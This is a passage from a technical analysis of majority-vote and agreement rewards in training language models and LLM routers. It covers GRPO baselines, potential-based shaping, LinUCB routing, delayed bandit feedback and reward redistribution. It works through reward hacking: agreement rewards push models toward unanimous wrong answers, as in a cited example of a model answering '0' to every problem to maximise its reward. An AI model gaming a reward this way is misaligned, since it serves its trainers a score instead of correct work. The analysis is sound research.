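- 0 or 1 with probability $0.6^4+4(0.4)(0.6)^3=0.4752$,
- 2 with probability $6(0.4)^2(0.6)^2=0.3456$,
- 3 or 4 with probability $4(0.4)^3(0.6)+0.4^4=0.1792$.

These cases settle what the fifth run earns:

| Correct runs among the other four | Probability | Reward if this run is correct | Reward if this run is wrong | Gap |
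|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0.4752 | 0 | $w$ | $-w$ |
| 2 | 0.3456 | $w+c$ | $w$ | $+c$ |
| 3 or 4 | 0.1792 | $w+c$ | $c$ | $+w$ |

Weighting each gap by its probability gives

$$0.3456\,c+(0.1792-0.4752)\,w=0.346\,c-0.296\,w$$

The correctness term favours correct runs by $0.346c$, and the winner bonus disfavours them by $0.296w$. The average update therefore points toward the correct answer only if $c$ is more than about $0.86w$.

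The table also shows that the two terms take effect in different situations. The correctness term gives a correct run a different reward from a wrong one only when the run is pivotal, meaning that the other four are split two against two. The bonus is the same for both answers in that case, because a pivotal run is always on the winning side. The bonus depends on the run's answer only when the other four runs have already settled the vote, and then it favours the answer they settled on.

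### How large the correctness term has to be

For five runs and two answers, the general gap is

$$6p^2(1-p)^2\,c+(2p-1)\big(1+2p(1-p)\big)\,w$$

The first part is one-fifth of the slope of voted accuracy from the previous section. The second part has the same sign as $2p-1$, so the bonus hurts whenever the model is wrong more often than right.

| Single-run accuracy | Correctness term | Winner bonus | $c$ must exceed |
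|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $+0.049c$ | $-0.944w$ | $19.4w$ |
| 0.2 | $+0.154c$ | $-0.792w$ | $5.2w$ |
| 0.3 | $+0.265c$ | $-0.568w$ | $2.1w$ |
| 0.4 | $+0.346c$ | $-0.296w$ | $0.86w$ |
| 0.5 | $+0.375c$ | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | $+0.346c$ | $+0.296w$ | no minimum |

At $p=0.2$, for example, the chance of a two-two split among the other four runs is $6(0.04)(0.64)=0.1536$. The bonus contributes $-0.6\times1.32=-0.792$, which is about 5.2 times as large in magnitude.

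Setting $c=w$ teaches the right answer only on questions where the model is already right at least about 39% of the time. Raising $c$ to $10w$ lowers this threshold to about 14%. No value of $c$ covers every question, because for small $p$ the required $c/w$ grows roughly as $1/(6p^2)$. If the other four runs all give the same wrong answer, switching the fifth to the correct answer loses it the reward $w$ without earning it $c$, because the vote doesn't change.

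Adding runs makes this worse. Going from five runs to fifteen at $p=0.4$ lowers the chance that a run is pivotal from 0.346 to 0.157 and increases the bonus's pull toward the wrong answer from 0.296 to 0.542. The threshold therefore rises from $0.86w$ to about $3.4w$. When each run is more likely to be wrong than right, a larger vote elects the wrong answer more often, so the bonus rewards that answer more often.

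### A group baseline deletes the correctness term

These thresholds assume that the correctness term reaches the update at all. In GRPO it doesn't. If the runs behind the group baseline are also the runs that voted, they all have the same correctness term, and the mean contains it in full. With $v$ for the winner's share of the votes and $\bar u$ for the average base term, subtracting the mean leaves

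$$r_i-\bar r=(u_i-\bar u)+w\big(\mathbb{1}(a_i=\hat a)-v\big)$$

and $c$ has disappeared. If the base terms are equal, only the winner bonus teaches, however large $c$ is.

For the votes A, A, A, B, B with $w=0.1$, $c=1$ and no base term, the rewards are 1.1 for each A run and 1.0 for each B run if A is correct. Their mean is 1.06, so the advantages are +0.04 and −0.06. If B is correct, the rewards are 0.1 and 0, the mean is 0.06, and the advantages are again +0.04 and −0.06. The model would therefore learn exactly the same thing without the external score.

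As the first section showed, a purely shared reward produces no update in GRPO, which a trainer would soon notice. The mixed reward is harder to diagnose because the advantages are not zero, the model changes, and the average reward in the training log still includes $c$.

Going through the same cases for the other four runs shows that subtracting the group mean only shrinks the gap created by the bonus to four-fifths of its size, or $-0.237w$ at $p=0.4$. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels $w$. In the example, the standard deviation is $0.49w$, so the advantages are +0.82 and −1.22 for any positive $w$. A bonus of 0.001 has the same effect on training as a bonus of 10, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to the denominator. Capping the bonus, as Guan and colleagues do in their router, would therefore be no safeguard in GRPO unless some other term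 also differed between runs.

The rule that a baseline leaves the average update unchanged doesn't apply here, because a mean that includes the vote's score depends on any pivotal run. The correctness term provides a learning signal only when a run is pivotal.

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, study TTRV, a method for training models that answer questions about images. TTRV rewards each answer by its share of the votes and adds a term based on the entropy of the answers, a measure of how spread out they are. The entropy term is the same for every run in the group, so, as they point out, it cancels when the trainer subtracts the group mean.

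### Ways to keep the external score

One solution is to take the baseline from other questions. In a batch of 128 questions, each question contributes 1/128 of the batch average, so subtracting that average leaves 127/128 of the correctness term. The threshold stays close to $0.86w$ at $p=0.4$. The drawback is the noise that comes with any shared reward. A running record of the vote's past success on the same question gives a better baseline, if training revisits each question often enough.

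A second way is to hold several votes on the same question. Suppose the trainer samples twenty runs and splits them into four groups of five, each with its own vote and its own external score. The votes may now disagree, and the correctness term can differ from run to run. Subtracting the mean of all twenty rewards leaves three-quarters of the correctness term and 95% of the bonus, so at $p=0.4$ the gap is

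$$0.259\,c-0.281\,w$$

and $c$ must exceed about $1.08w$. Using only the other three groups as the baseline restores the original $0.86w$, because their rewards don't depend on the run in question. On hard questions the extra votes seldom help. At $p=0.2$ a five-run vote succeeds 5.8% of the time, so all four votes fail in 79% of cases, and the bonus is again the only thing that distinguishes the runs.

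Scoring each run individually works better than either. If each run whose own answer is correct receives $c$, the correctness term puts correct runs ahead of wrong ones by the full $c$ at every accuracy. The bonus can put a correct run behind a wrong one by at most $w$, so any $c$ above $w$ ranks correct runs above wrong ones in every group, even when only one run is correct. Subtracting the group mean doesn't change that ranking.

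Esmaeilkhani and Latecki use individual scores from a judge, a model trained to check whether a proposed answer fits the image. They add the judge's score $s$ to the logarithm of the answer's vote share $f$, weighted by $w$. A rare answer $a$ then earns more than a popular answer $b$ when

$$s(a)-s(b)>w\log\frac{f(b)}{f(a)}$$

In one example, a model labels a picture of a hummingbird as "bird" in 21 of 32 runs and as "hummingbird" in 4. With $w=1$, the judge's odds in favour of "hummingbird" must be more than $21/4=5.25$ times its odds in favour of "bird". This threshold depends on how lopsided the vote is, but with 32 runs it can't exceed 31, the factor required when a single run opposes 31 others. The threshold for a shared correctness term grows without bound.

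If the only external score is a verdict on the voted answer, the trainer can multiply the reward terms instead of adding them, so that a run receives the bonus only when the verdict is favourable. A correct run at $p=0.4$ then receives $w$ with probability 0.525, and a wrong run never does. Subtracting the group mean doesn't cancel this reward, because runs that match the voted answer receive a different amount from runs that don't. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea, using a computer-checked proof as the verdict. When the verdict is unfavourable, this rule alone gives every run zero, so the model learns nothing from the group.

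### The tipping point of a pure agreement reward

Without the correctness term, what remains is the agreement reward. Its gap for five runs is the second part of the general formula,

$$(2p-1)\big(1+2p(1-p)\big)\,w$$

The second factor is always positive, so the gap is negative below $p=1/2$, zero at $1/2$ and positive above it. At $1/2$ the average update is zero, but any small deviation grows. A model that is right 51% of the time on a question drifts toward always being right, and one at 49% drifts toward always being wrong. The drift ends only when all the runs agree, because the advantages in every group are then zero.

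The tipping point is $p = 1/2$ for any odd number of runs, because swapping the two answers swaps $p$ with $1-p$ and reverses the sign of the gap. With more than two answers, the most likely answer gains on average, even if its probability is below 1/2. A correct answer with probability 0.4 therefore gains on average if six wrong answers have probability 0.1 each, but loses if a single wrong answer has probability 0.6.

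Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) state the drift as a proposition, "Model Collapse", in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*. Let $y^*$ be the model's most likely answer to a question. They conclude that gradient ascent on the agreement reward makes the probability of $y^*$ converge to 1, and that if $y^*$ is wrong, the model ends up exploiting the reward. They analyse a *tabular* policy, which has a separate adjustable number for every possible answer, and assume that any penalty for moving away from the starting model is small.

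The proof follows the logarithm of the probability of $y^*$ through one step of size $\eta$:

$$\ln\pi_{t+1}(y^*)\approx\ln\pi_t(y^*)+\eta\,\pi_t(y^*)\,\lVert\nabla\ln\pi_t(y^*)\rVert^2$$

The added term is never negative, and nothing offsets it because no other answer earns a reward. The log-probability therefore keeps rising, but it cannot exceed zero. Zhang and colleagues infer that it converges to zero, so the probability converges to 1.

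That inference is incomplete, since an increasing sequence with an upper bound can converge to a limit below that bound. For a tabular policy, a short argument rules this out. If the probability converged to some $q<1$, the squared gradient would stay at or above $(1-q)^2$, so each step would add at least a fixed amount to the probability, and it could not converge.

A more important simplification is that the proof assumes the most likely answer wins every vote. In practice, a less likely answer can win. The correct answer wins 32% of five-run votes at $p=0.4$ and 41% at $p=0.45$. The gap formula accounts for these upsets and still gives a drift toward the most likely answer, so the conclusion holds on average. But a training run that starts near the tipping point can go either way, depending on its first few votes.

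A penalty for moving away from the starting model can stop the drift short of unanimity. The usual choice is a KL penalty, weighted by a strength $\beta$, which grows as the model's probabilities move away from the original ones. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan show that, for a given voted answer, the best trade-off between agreement and penalty multiplies that answer's original odds by $e^{1/\beta}$. If a wrong answer starts at 60%, its odds are 1.5. With $\beta=1$, the odds rise to 4.1, and the answer's probability settles at about 80%. In practice $\beta$ is usually much smaller. Chen and colleagues use 0.005, which gives a multiplier of $e^{200}$. GRPO changes the scale of the rewards somewhat, but not enough to matter with a multiplier that large.

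### What GRPO's scaling adds

Chen and colleagues examine how GRPO's division by the standard deviation interacts with the agreement reward. If a share $v$ of the runs gave the winning answer, the mean reward is $v$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{v(1-v)}$. The advantages are therefore

$$\hat A_{\text{winner}}=\frac{1-v}{\sqrt{v(1-v)}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-v}{v}},\qquad \hat A_{\text{dissenter}}=\frac{-v}{\sqrt{v(1-v)}}=-\sqrt{\frac{v}{1-v}}$$

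| Winner's share | Each winner | Each dissenter | Share of winners × their advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +0.82 | −1.22 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | +0.33 | −3.00 | 0.30 |
| 63 of 64 | +0.13 | −7.94 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As the consensus strengthens, the advantage for each run that agrees with it shrinks toward zero, while the penalty for each run that disagrees grows without limit. Chen and colleagues argue that this suppresses exploration and pushes the model toward a single answer. They add that GRPO's clipping, which limits how far one update can move the model, doesn't help because it leaves the sign of the advantage unchanged.

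The formula is right, but group size limits the penalty. In a group of $G$ runs, the largest possible penalty falls on a lone dissenter and equals $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 2.65 for the eight runs per question that Chen and colleagues use. The total push, in the last column, gets weaker as the vote becomes more lopsided. Dissenters contribute the same total with the opposite sign, since their larger penalties apply to fewer runs. The same scaling occurs when GRPO scores runs individually. If one of ten runs is correct, it gets +3 and each of the others gets −0.33.

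GRPO's scaling gives the rarest answer in a group the most weight. This is useful when the rare answer is correct and rewarded, but it does the most damage when the majority vote labels a correct answer as wrong. If nine runs agree on a mistake and the tenth is correct, individual scoring gives the tenth run +3, while the agreement reward gives it −3.

Leaving out the division would slow the drift but not reverse it. The total push on each side would be $v(1-v)$, which is 0.24 at a share of 0.6 and 0.09 at a share of 0.9. The division roughly doubles the push at 0.6 and more than triples it at 0.9, so it has the largest relative effect when the runs are already close to unanimous.

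### Why the bonus can change which answer is best

Rewards for intermediate progress are common in reinforcement learning, and some of them are harmless. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which in 1999. A well-known failure from the time involved a simulated bicycle that earned a reward for moving toward its goal and paid nothing for moving away. It learned to ride in circles. Their remedy is to attach a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to every state $s$, and to pay the change in potential at each step:

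$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards. By the theorem, adding $F$ to the reward of any task doesn't change which policies are best. Conversely, any extra reward not of this form makes the wrong behaviour best in at least one task.

In a language model's run, each state is the text so far and each step adds a token. Without discounting, the payments along the run add up to the final potential minus the initial one:

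$$\sum_t\big(\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\Phi(s_{\text{end}})-\Phi(s_{\text{start}})$$

The theorem requires the potential to have the same value, conventionally zero, wherever a run ends. The shaping rewards then sum to $-\Phi(s_{\text{start}})$, which depends only on the question, so every run on the same question receives the same total regardless of its reasoning or answer.

A winner bonus violates this condition because it adds $w$ to runs that end in the popular answer, and no later payment cancels it. Suppose the original reward is the shared correctness term $c$ and the other four runs are each right 40% of the time. Without a bonus, a run does best by answering correctly. With the bonus and $c=0.5w$, a correct answer earns $0.79w$ on average and a wrong one earns $0.91w$, so the run does better by answering wrongly. With $c=w$, a correct answer earns $1.05w$ and a wrong one earns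 $1.00w$, so the correct answer is best again. The difference utilities in the previous section avoid the problem much as a potential does, because the amount they subtract doesn't depend on the run's own answer.

If the bonus is the whole reward, the true answer doesn't affect which behavior gets the most reward. Zhang and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that answers "0" to every mathematics problem. Its runs always agree, so it gets the maximum reward.

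A trainer could turn the vote into a proper potential, for example by rewarding a run whenever its reasoning makes the popular answer more likely and deducting the total at the end. This might help a method that assigns credit to individual steps. But no potential-based bonus has any effect in methods like GRPO that give each run a single number, because the net bonus is the same for every run and subtracting the group mean removes it.

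### Where the bonus helps

The bonus is useful on questions that the model usually gets right. At $p=0.9$ with five runs, it favours correct runs by $0.944w$, nearly as much as scoring each run against a reference answer would with a reward of the same size. A shared correctness term favours them by only $0.049c$, because a single run rarely changes the result of the vote. The shared term therefore provides little training signal on such questions, whereas the bonus provides a strong one without any labels.

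The bonus also gives a signal more often than leave-one-out credit. At the same accuracy, it distinguishes between runs in every group that isn't unanimous, which is 41% of groups, while leave-one-out credit is nonzero in only 8%.

A model that agrees with itself more often also needs fewer runs to answer a question. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan estimate how many it takes before a sequential test can declare the leading answer to be the model's likeliest one:

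$$N\approx\frac{2(p_1+p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}\,\ln\frac1\varepsilon$$

With an accepted risk of error of $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the test needs about 150 runs when the top two answers have probabilities $p_1 = 0.6$ and $p_2 = 0.4$, and about 17 when the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The wider gap saves just as many runs when the leading answer is wrong, because the test only identifies the answer the model tends to give.

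Whether the gains outweigh the losses depends on how many questions have a correct majority. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on 70 questions and 20% of the time on 30 others, and suppose it learns about each question separately. Its single-run accuracy starts at 62%. If training on the agreement reward continues until every run gives the initial majority answer, accuracy rises to 70%, which is also what a vote over very many runs would have scored before training. The accuracy of a five-run vote rises from 68% to 70%. But the chance that at least one of five runs is correct falls from 90% to 70%, because the model no longer gives any correct answers on the 30 harder questions.

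Esmaeilkhani and Latecki note that agreement rewards work on multiple-choice questions about images but often fail when the model has to produce the answer itself, because a vague answer such as "bird" can collect votes on many different pictures. Before training on vote shares, their model said "hummingbird" in 4 of 32 runs. After training, it said "bird" in every run.

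## Rewards that arrive after the vote: a routing system and the theory of delay

Symphony-Coord, the system by Guan and colleagues, trains only the router that assigns work to the language models, not the models that answer the questions. The router has to choose models before they run, and it receives its reward only after they have voted.

### How the router learns

The system draws up several plans (three by default) for splitting a task into subtasks, and runs each subtask three times. To choose each agent, a filter keeps the few whose stated abilities and past record best fit the subtask, and the router picks one of them. A majority vote then decides the subtask's answer. If there are several plans, a second vote chooses among their outputs, giving more weight to plans whose agents matched their subtasks well.

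After the vote, run $i$ earns a version of the shaped reward from the previous section:

$$r_i=\mathbb{1}(\text{valid}_i)+b_{\text{win}}\,\mathbb{1}(a_i=\hat a)+q(\hat a)-\lambda\sqrt{\ell_i}$$

Here the correctness term $q(\hat a)$ can also be a penalty. It is $+b_{\text{corr}}$ if the voted answer is correct, $-p_{\text{inc}}$ if it is wrong, and zero if no reference answer is available. The deduction for slowness is proportional to the square root of the run's latency $\ell_i$, so a run that takes four times as long has only twice the deduction. The system copies the full $r_i$ to every step's record in run $i$, without dividing it among the steps.

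The router uses these records in LinUCB, a standard method for *bandit* problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees the result of that option only. A list of numbers $x$ describes each possible choice. It contains a constant, the similarity between the agent's abilities and the subtask, and measures of the agent's state such as its load. LinUCB fits a linear formula $x^\top\hat\theta$ to past rewards and picks the agent with the highest

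$$x^\top\hat\theta+\beta\sqrt{x^\top A^{-1}x}$$

where $A$ summarises the choices made so far. The second part is large for unfamiliar choices, so the router tries them before settling down.

LinUCB subtracts no baseline, but the constant in $x$ acts much like one because the fit assigns the average reward to it. GRPO's group baseline would cancel the correctness term, but this average does not, because it covers all past tasks and not only the runs in one vote.

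The router always picks the highest-scoring agent and updates its scores only after the vote, so all three runs of a subtask tend to go to the same agent unless its load or speed changes between runs. The winner bonus then measures how often an agent's runs match their own majority. With two possible answers and accuracy $p$, a run matches the three-run vote with probability $1-p(1-p)$. This is 0.91 for an agent that is right 90% of the time, 0.76 for one that is right 60% of the time, and 0.91 again for one that is right 10% of the time. Without reference answers, the agent that is nearly always wrong therefore earns the bonus more often than the one that is right 60% of the time.

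A small correctness term fixes this case. A vote over three runs gives the right answer 64.8% of the time for the 60% agent, compared with 2.8% for the 10% agent, so the better agent receives more reward when $b_{\text{corr}}+p_{\text{inc}}$ exceeds about a quarter of $b_{\text{win}}$. If different agents supply the runs in one vote, the stricter thresholds from the previous section apply.

Besides capping the bonus, Guan and colleagues propose lowering it when the consensus becomes too concentrated. The cap matters in this system because LinUCB doesn't rescale rewards as GRPO does. Concentration is a weaker guide because it can be just as high for a bad agent as for a good one. Three runs are unanimous 73% of the time both for an agent that is right 90% of the time and for one that is wrong 90% of the time, so lowering the bonus penalizes both equally. It does give the correctness term more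 relative weight, if the reward has one.

They also prove a bound on the router's *regret*, the expected reward it loses by not always choosing the best agent. For $T$ choices, each described by $d$ numbers, the bound grows roughly as $d\sqrt T$. The proof covers immediate feedback and treats deferred updates separately. It also assumes that the noise in each reward averages to zero given all earlier events, which fails when several steps receive copies of one reward. A task with three runs of four steps each produces twelve records. If the shared verdict is the main source of noise and the choices have similar descriptions, those records contain about as much information as one, but LinUCB's margin of uncertainty shrinks by a factor of about $\sqrt{12}\approx3.5$. The router may then stop exploring too early.

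Low regret means high reward, but not necessarily high accuracy. Guan and colleagues translate their regret bound into task quality for the case where the reward represents the probability of success. A reward that includes a winner bonus doesn't represent that probability, so the translation doesn't cover it.

### What the reported results can support

Guan and colleagues tested the system with several language models on GSM8K, a set of difficult reasoning tasks called BBH, and medical questions. It beat the best single-agent method by 8.5 to 22 percentage points on GSM8K and by 27 to 33 points on the medical questions. It beat the strongest competing multi-agent system by an average of only 1.0 to 4.7 points.

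Learning to route clearly helped. On the medical questions, adding the LinUCB selector raised test accuracy from 51% to 73%, and filtering the candidates as well raised it to 79%. In another test, Guan and colleagues made an agent deteriorate partway through a stream of tasks. The share of successful calls fell only from 89% to 84% when the router kept learning, but from 90% to 17% when they froze it. The reward there was whether the call had worked, so the test is good evidence for continued learning but doesn't cover rewards that come from a vote.

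The component tests don't isolate the winner bonus. They remove the selector, the filter or parts of the matching score, but keep the reward design the same. The system could have improved because of the bonus, in spite of it, or mostly because of the correctness term. A direct test would run the same stream of tasks with $b_{\text{win}}$ set to zero, and ideally again without reference answers.

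Some of the smaller differences may also be noise. The system scored 86% on the medical test with three runs per subtask, 79% with one and 80% with five. The test has 100 questions, so if we treat the results as independent samples, these gaps of six and seven points are only slightly larger than their standard error of about five points.

In one experiment, Guan and colleagues tested the effect of delay by applying updates after every 1, 5, 10, 20 or 50 completed tasks in a stream of 1,000. Updating after every ten tasks gave nearly the same final accuracy as updating after every task, and longer waits lowered it gradually. The system could still match each reward to the choice it belonged to, so the experiment measures only the effect of late information and not the other problems a delayed reward can cause.

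### Waiting for the slowest run

A vote over all the runs can't finish until the last run ends. If the running times are independent and exponentially distributed with a mean of one minute, three runs take 1.83 minutes on average to finish and five take 2.28, because each added run could be a very slow one.

The latency deduction in Symphony-Coord doesn't reflect how much each run delays the vote. If the slowest of five runs takes another minute, it delays the vote by a minute, while the fourth-slowest could take longer without delaying anything. Yet the deduction depends on each run's own time, and because it grows with the square root of that time, an extra minute increases it least for the slowest runs.

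A system could also stop once three of five runs agree, since the other two can't change the result. If the first three to finish agree, the vote takes only 0.78 minutes on average. The unfinished runs would then have no answers to compare with the winner, so the trainer would have to leave them out of the update. If correct reasoning tends to take longer, this would exclude correct runs more often than wrong ones.

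### Updating a policy that has changed

While the verdict is on its way, training may go on. The reward then concerns runs from an old version $\pi_{\text{old}}$ of the model, but the update changes a newer version $\pi_{\text{new}}$. The usual correction is to weight each run by the ratio

$$\rho_i=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}$$

so that runs which have become more common count for more. When each run has its own score, this is enough to make the average update right.

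The score of a vote depends on all $k$ runs, so an exact correction needs the product of ratios $\rho_1\rho_2\cdots\rho_k$, which is noisy. Suppose the model's accuracy on a two-answer question has risen from 40% to 60% and nothing else has changed. A correct run then gets a weight of 1.5 and a wrong one a weight of 0.67. The variance of a single weight is 0.17, and the variance of a product of five is 1.16. Real ratios vary far more because they cover whole texts, not only final answers.

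Using only the run's own ratio keeps the noise down, but it captures only how the result would change if one run came from the new model and the others still came from the old one. If accuracy has risen from 20% to 40%, the four old runs split evenly 15% of the time, whereas four new ones would do so 35% of the time. The correctness term therefore gives correct runs less than half the push it should, although with two answers the update still points in the right direction. A winner bonus can point the update in the wrong direction, because the answer labeled the winner under an outdated model may be one that the current model would vote down.

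LinUCB needs no ratios because it estimates the reward of a choice, not the gradient of a policy. Old observations remain useful while the average reward for a given choice stays the same, but that average may change when the reward depends on a vote. If an agent that is right 60% of the time votes with two others, it matches the winning answer 60% of the time when the others are each right 20% of the time, and 76% of the time when they are each right 60% of the time. The agent's reward therefore rises as the router finds better partners for it, even though the agent hasn't changed.

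Guan and colleagues suggest handling such drift by fitting only the most recent $W$ observations. They explain that a shorter window follows changes faster but is noisier. Their bound incorrectly reverses these effects, with a noise term that grows with $W$ and a drift term that shrinks. The rate they derive, $dT^{2/3}V^{1/3}$ for a total drift of $V$, would follow from a noise term of $dT/\sqrt W$ and a drift term of $WV$.

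### Losing track of what earned the reward

Late feedback can also arrive without showing which choice produced it. *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback* (Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) studies this problem, with online advertising as the main example. A customer may buy a product days after seeing several advertisements, and the seller may not know which of them led to the sale.

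In their setting, a learner chooses one of $K$ options in each of $T$ rounds. Each choice produces a reward between 0 and 1, which arrives after a random delay $\tau$. At the end of a round, the learner sees only the sum of all the rewards that arrive in it:

$$X_t=\sum_{s\le t}R_s\,\mathbb{1}(s+\tau_s=t)$$

A total of 2 might come from two recent choices or from five older ones. If the learner switches options every round, it is unlikely to distinguish the two cases.

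The solution is to repeat one option for a long block of rounds, so that most rewards arriving during the block come from that option. Some rewards from earlier choices still arrive near the start of the block, and some from the current option haven't arrived by the end. On average, these errors change the block's total by at most the mean delay $\mathbb{E}[\tau]$. With a mean delay of 50 rounds, the average reward per round could be off by up to 0.5 in a 100-round block, but only 0.05 in a 1,000-round block.

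The algorithm, ODAF, works in phases. In each phase, it plays each remaining option in its own block, averages all the rewards that have arrived during that option's blocks so far, and drops any option whose average is below the best by more than a set tolerance. Then it halves the tolerance and lengthens the blocks. Some versions add a *bridge period* between phases, in which the algorithm plays one surviving option and discards the observations. Without it, late rewards that arrive in the next phase could depend on the same chance outcomes that decided which options survived.

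If the delay has a known upper limit, the analysis gets tighter. In a long enough block, the stray rewards can come only from the option played just before. That option also survived the last elimination, so its average reward is probably close to the current option's, and the stray rewards nearly make up for the current option's rewards that arrive after the block ends.

Pike-Burke and colleagues compare their results with those of Joulani and colleagues, who studied late rewards with a known source in 2013. The worst-case regret bounds, without constant factors, are as follows.

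| What the learner sees | What it knows about the delay | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Each reward at once | no delay | $\sqrt{KT\log T}$ |
| Each reward late, with its source | nothing | $\sqrt{KT\log T}+K\,\mathbb{E}[\tau]$ |
| Only the sum | mean | $\sqrt{KT\log K}+K\,\mathbb{E}[\tau]\log T$ |
| Only the sum | mean and a moderate upper limit | $\sqrt{KT\log K}+K\,\mathbb{E}[\tau]$ |
| Only the sum | mean and variance | $\sqrt{KT\log K}+K\,\mathbb{E}[\tau]+K\,\mathrm{Var}(\tau)$ |

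Delay adds to the regret but doesn't multiply it, and not knowing each reward's source raises the bound little or not at all. In simulations with two options, whose mean rewards were 0.5 and 0.6, ODAF had more regret than a method that knew the sources, but the ratio between the two settled at a constant over 250,000 rounds. When delays varied widely, the version that used the variance had only just eliminated the worse option by the end. For exponential delays with a mean of 50, the variance is 2,500, so the last term in the table is fifty times the one before it.

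Voting poses almost the opposite problem to the advertising one. In advertising, each choice produced its own reward, but the learner couldn't see which choice a reward came from. Symphony-Coord records which agent took each step of each run, but the vote produces a single score for all the runs together, and the records don't show how much each run contributed to it.

It would help only partly if the router used one agent for every run over a block of questions, recorded how often the vote succeeded, and then switched to the next agent. This would rank the agents by how well each does when it supplies every vote, but it could miss the best team. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of question, and each of three agents always fails on a different kind and always succeeds on the other two. Each agent would score 67% in its own block, so the router would have no basis for choosing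 between them. A team with one run from each agent would get two correct votes out of three on every question and score 100%.

The router could treat whole teams as the options and repeat each one in blocks, but ten agents form 220 teams of three if an agent can appear more than once. A smaller experiment keeps two of the runs fixed and changes which agent produces the third. The average change in the score is that agent's contribution to that team, which is a leave-one-out comparison made over many tasks.

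### Spreading a late reward over agents and steps

Another line of work tries to split one late reward into many small ones, usually by assuming that the late reward is their sum. In *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020) consider a learner that sees only the total reward for a sequence of actions and recovers the individual rewards by least squares. For example, if actions $a$ and $b$ together earn 3, $a$ and $c$ earn 5, and $b$ and $c$ earn 4, then $a$ is worth 2, $b$ is worth 1 and $c$ is worth 3.

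Later methods replace this calculation with a trained model that predicts a reward for each step. *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation* (2025) describes the common approach, which trains the model until its predictions add up to the observed total. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (2021) also treats the total as the sum of the step rewards and leaves other ways of combining them to future work.

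*EBaReT* (2025), a method for bidding on advertisements, divides the total reward of a "bag" of consecutive steps. A separate model gives each step a score $d$, and the step receives the share

$$\hat r_t=\frac{e^{d_t/\beta}}{\sum_{j\in\text{bag}}e^{d_j/\beta}}\times(\text{total reward of the bag})$$

A small $\beta$ gives nearly all of the reward to the highest-scoring step, and a large $\beta$ divides it almost equally among the steps. The shares are always positive and add up to the total reward.

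Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues (2025), in *TAR²*, divide a team's final reward over both agents and time steps. Agent $i$ receives at step $t$

$$r_{i,t}=w^{\text{agent}}_{i,t}\,w^{\text{time}}_t\,R$$

where $R$ is the team's final reward. The time weights add up to one over the episode, and the agent weights add up to one at each step. A neural network learns the weights from what the agents saw and did and from how the episode ended. In three football tasks and three combat tasks, the method reached higher returns than an equal division and several other learned divisions. Training became unstable when Kapoor and colleagues removed the requirement that the parts add up to the total.

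These tests suited the assumption because the late reward was a sum by construction. The environments normally give rewards throughout an episode, but the experimenters added them up and released the total at the end. Advertising revenue is also a sum, since it is the total of separate sales.

Kapoor and colleagues also claim that adding the redistributed rewards leaves the best policies and the direction of each agent's update unchanged, in line with the potential-based shaping of the previous section. Weights that add up to one don't ensure this, because they fix the team's total but an agent can still get more reward by increasing its own share. Suppose one policy makes the team succeed every time and gives the agent 20% of the credit, while another makes it succeed 90% of the time and gives the agent 50%. If the agent receives the original team reward of 1 plus its share for each success,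 it averages 1.2 from the first policy and 1.35 from the second, so it prefers the worse one. The claim holds if the agent's share doesn't depend on its own behaviour, but the network computes the weights from that behaviour.

How closely a sum of per-run contributions can approximate a vote's score depends on how accurate the runs are. With five independent runs and two possible answers, the best formula that adds a fixed amount for each correct run explains 70% of the variation in the score when each run is right half the time. When each run is right 10% of the time, the best such formula explains only 13%, because the first two correct runs add nothing and the third raises the score from zero to its full value.

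A poor fit can still give useful credit. At 10% accuracy, the least-squares formula gives a correct run a value 0.049 higher than a wrong one, which equals the average difference a correct run makes to the vote. A trainer that used this number directly would push toward the right answer in every group that contains both answers, even when the vote wasn't close. The model making the prediction would need to recognise correct runs, and it could learn to do so from past votes only if some of them had succeeded.

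Forcing the credits to add up to the actual score removes this advantage. If a failed vote scores 0, any positive share of it is also 0, so two correct runs that lose to three wrong ones earn nothing, however good the weights are. If a failed vote scores −1, as it might with a penalty like $p_{\text{inc}}$, both correct runs receive part of the penalty. EBaReT and TAR² both use positive shares, so neither can reward a correct minority when the vote fails.

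Dividing a run's reward among its own steps is a more natural use. Symphony-Coord gives every step the full reward of its run, so good and bad steps in the same run get the same credit. One mistake can ruin the answer, so a run's result isn't a sum of its steps' contributions either, but it can be much closer to one than the result of a lopsided vote is. If a run succeeds only when three independent steps all succeed, and each succeeds 80% of the time, an additive formula explains 79% of the variation in the result.

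## Training experiments in which the voted or pooled answer is scored against the truth

Several research groups have trained language models on questions with known answers and scored the combined output of a group of runs instead of each run. Most of these experiments test only how to divide the group's score among its runs. Tang and colleagues tested whether to score single runs or the group when the answer is chosen by majority vote.

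### Training for a four-run vote

The main experiments used a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and the MATH problems, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. Each update used four runs on each of 64 problems. Three versions of the training had the same settings but credited each run differently: by its own correctness, by leave-one-out credit for the four-run vote, or by that leave-one-out credit minus its mean.

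During training, leave-one-out credit had the highest voted accuracy by a small margin, mostly because of the harder problems. The mean-subtracted version did about as well as individual scoring. On the test problems, leave-one-out credit did slightly worse than individual scoring, while the mean-subtracted version did slightly better once the model was far from its starting point.

Leave-one-out credit also gave the best single-run accuracy in training, so its lead there may not have come from aiming at the vote. A method that traded single-run accuracy for a more accurate vote should have done worse on single runs.

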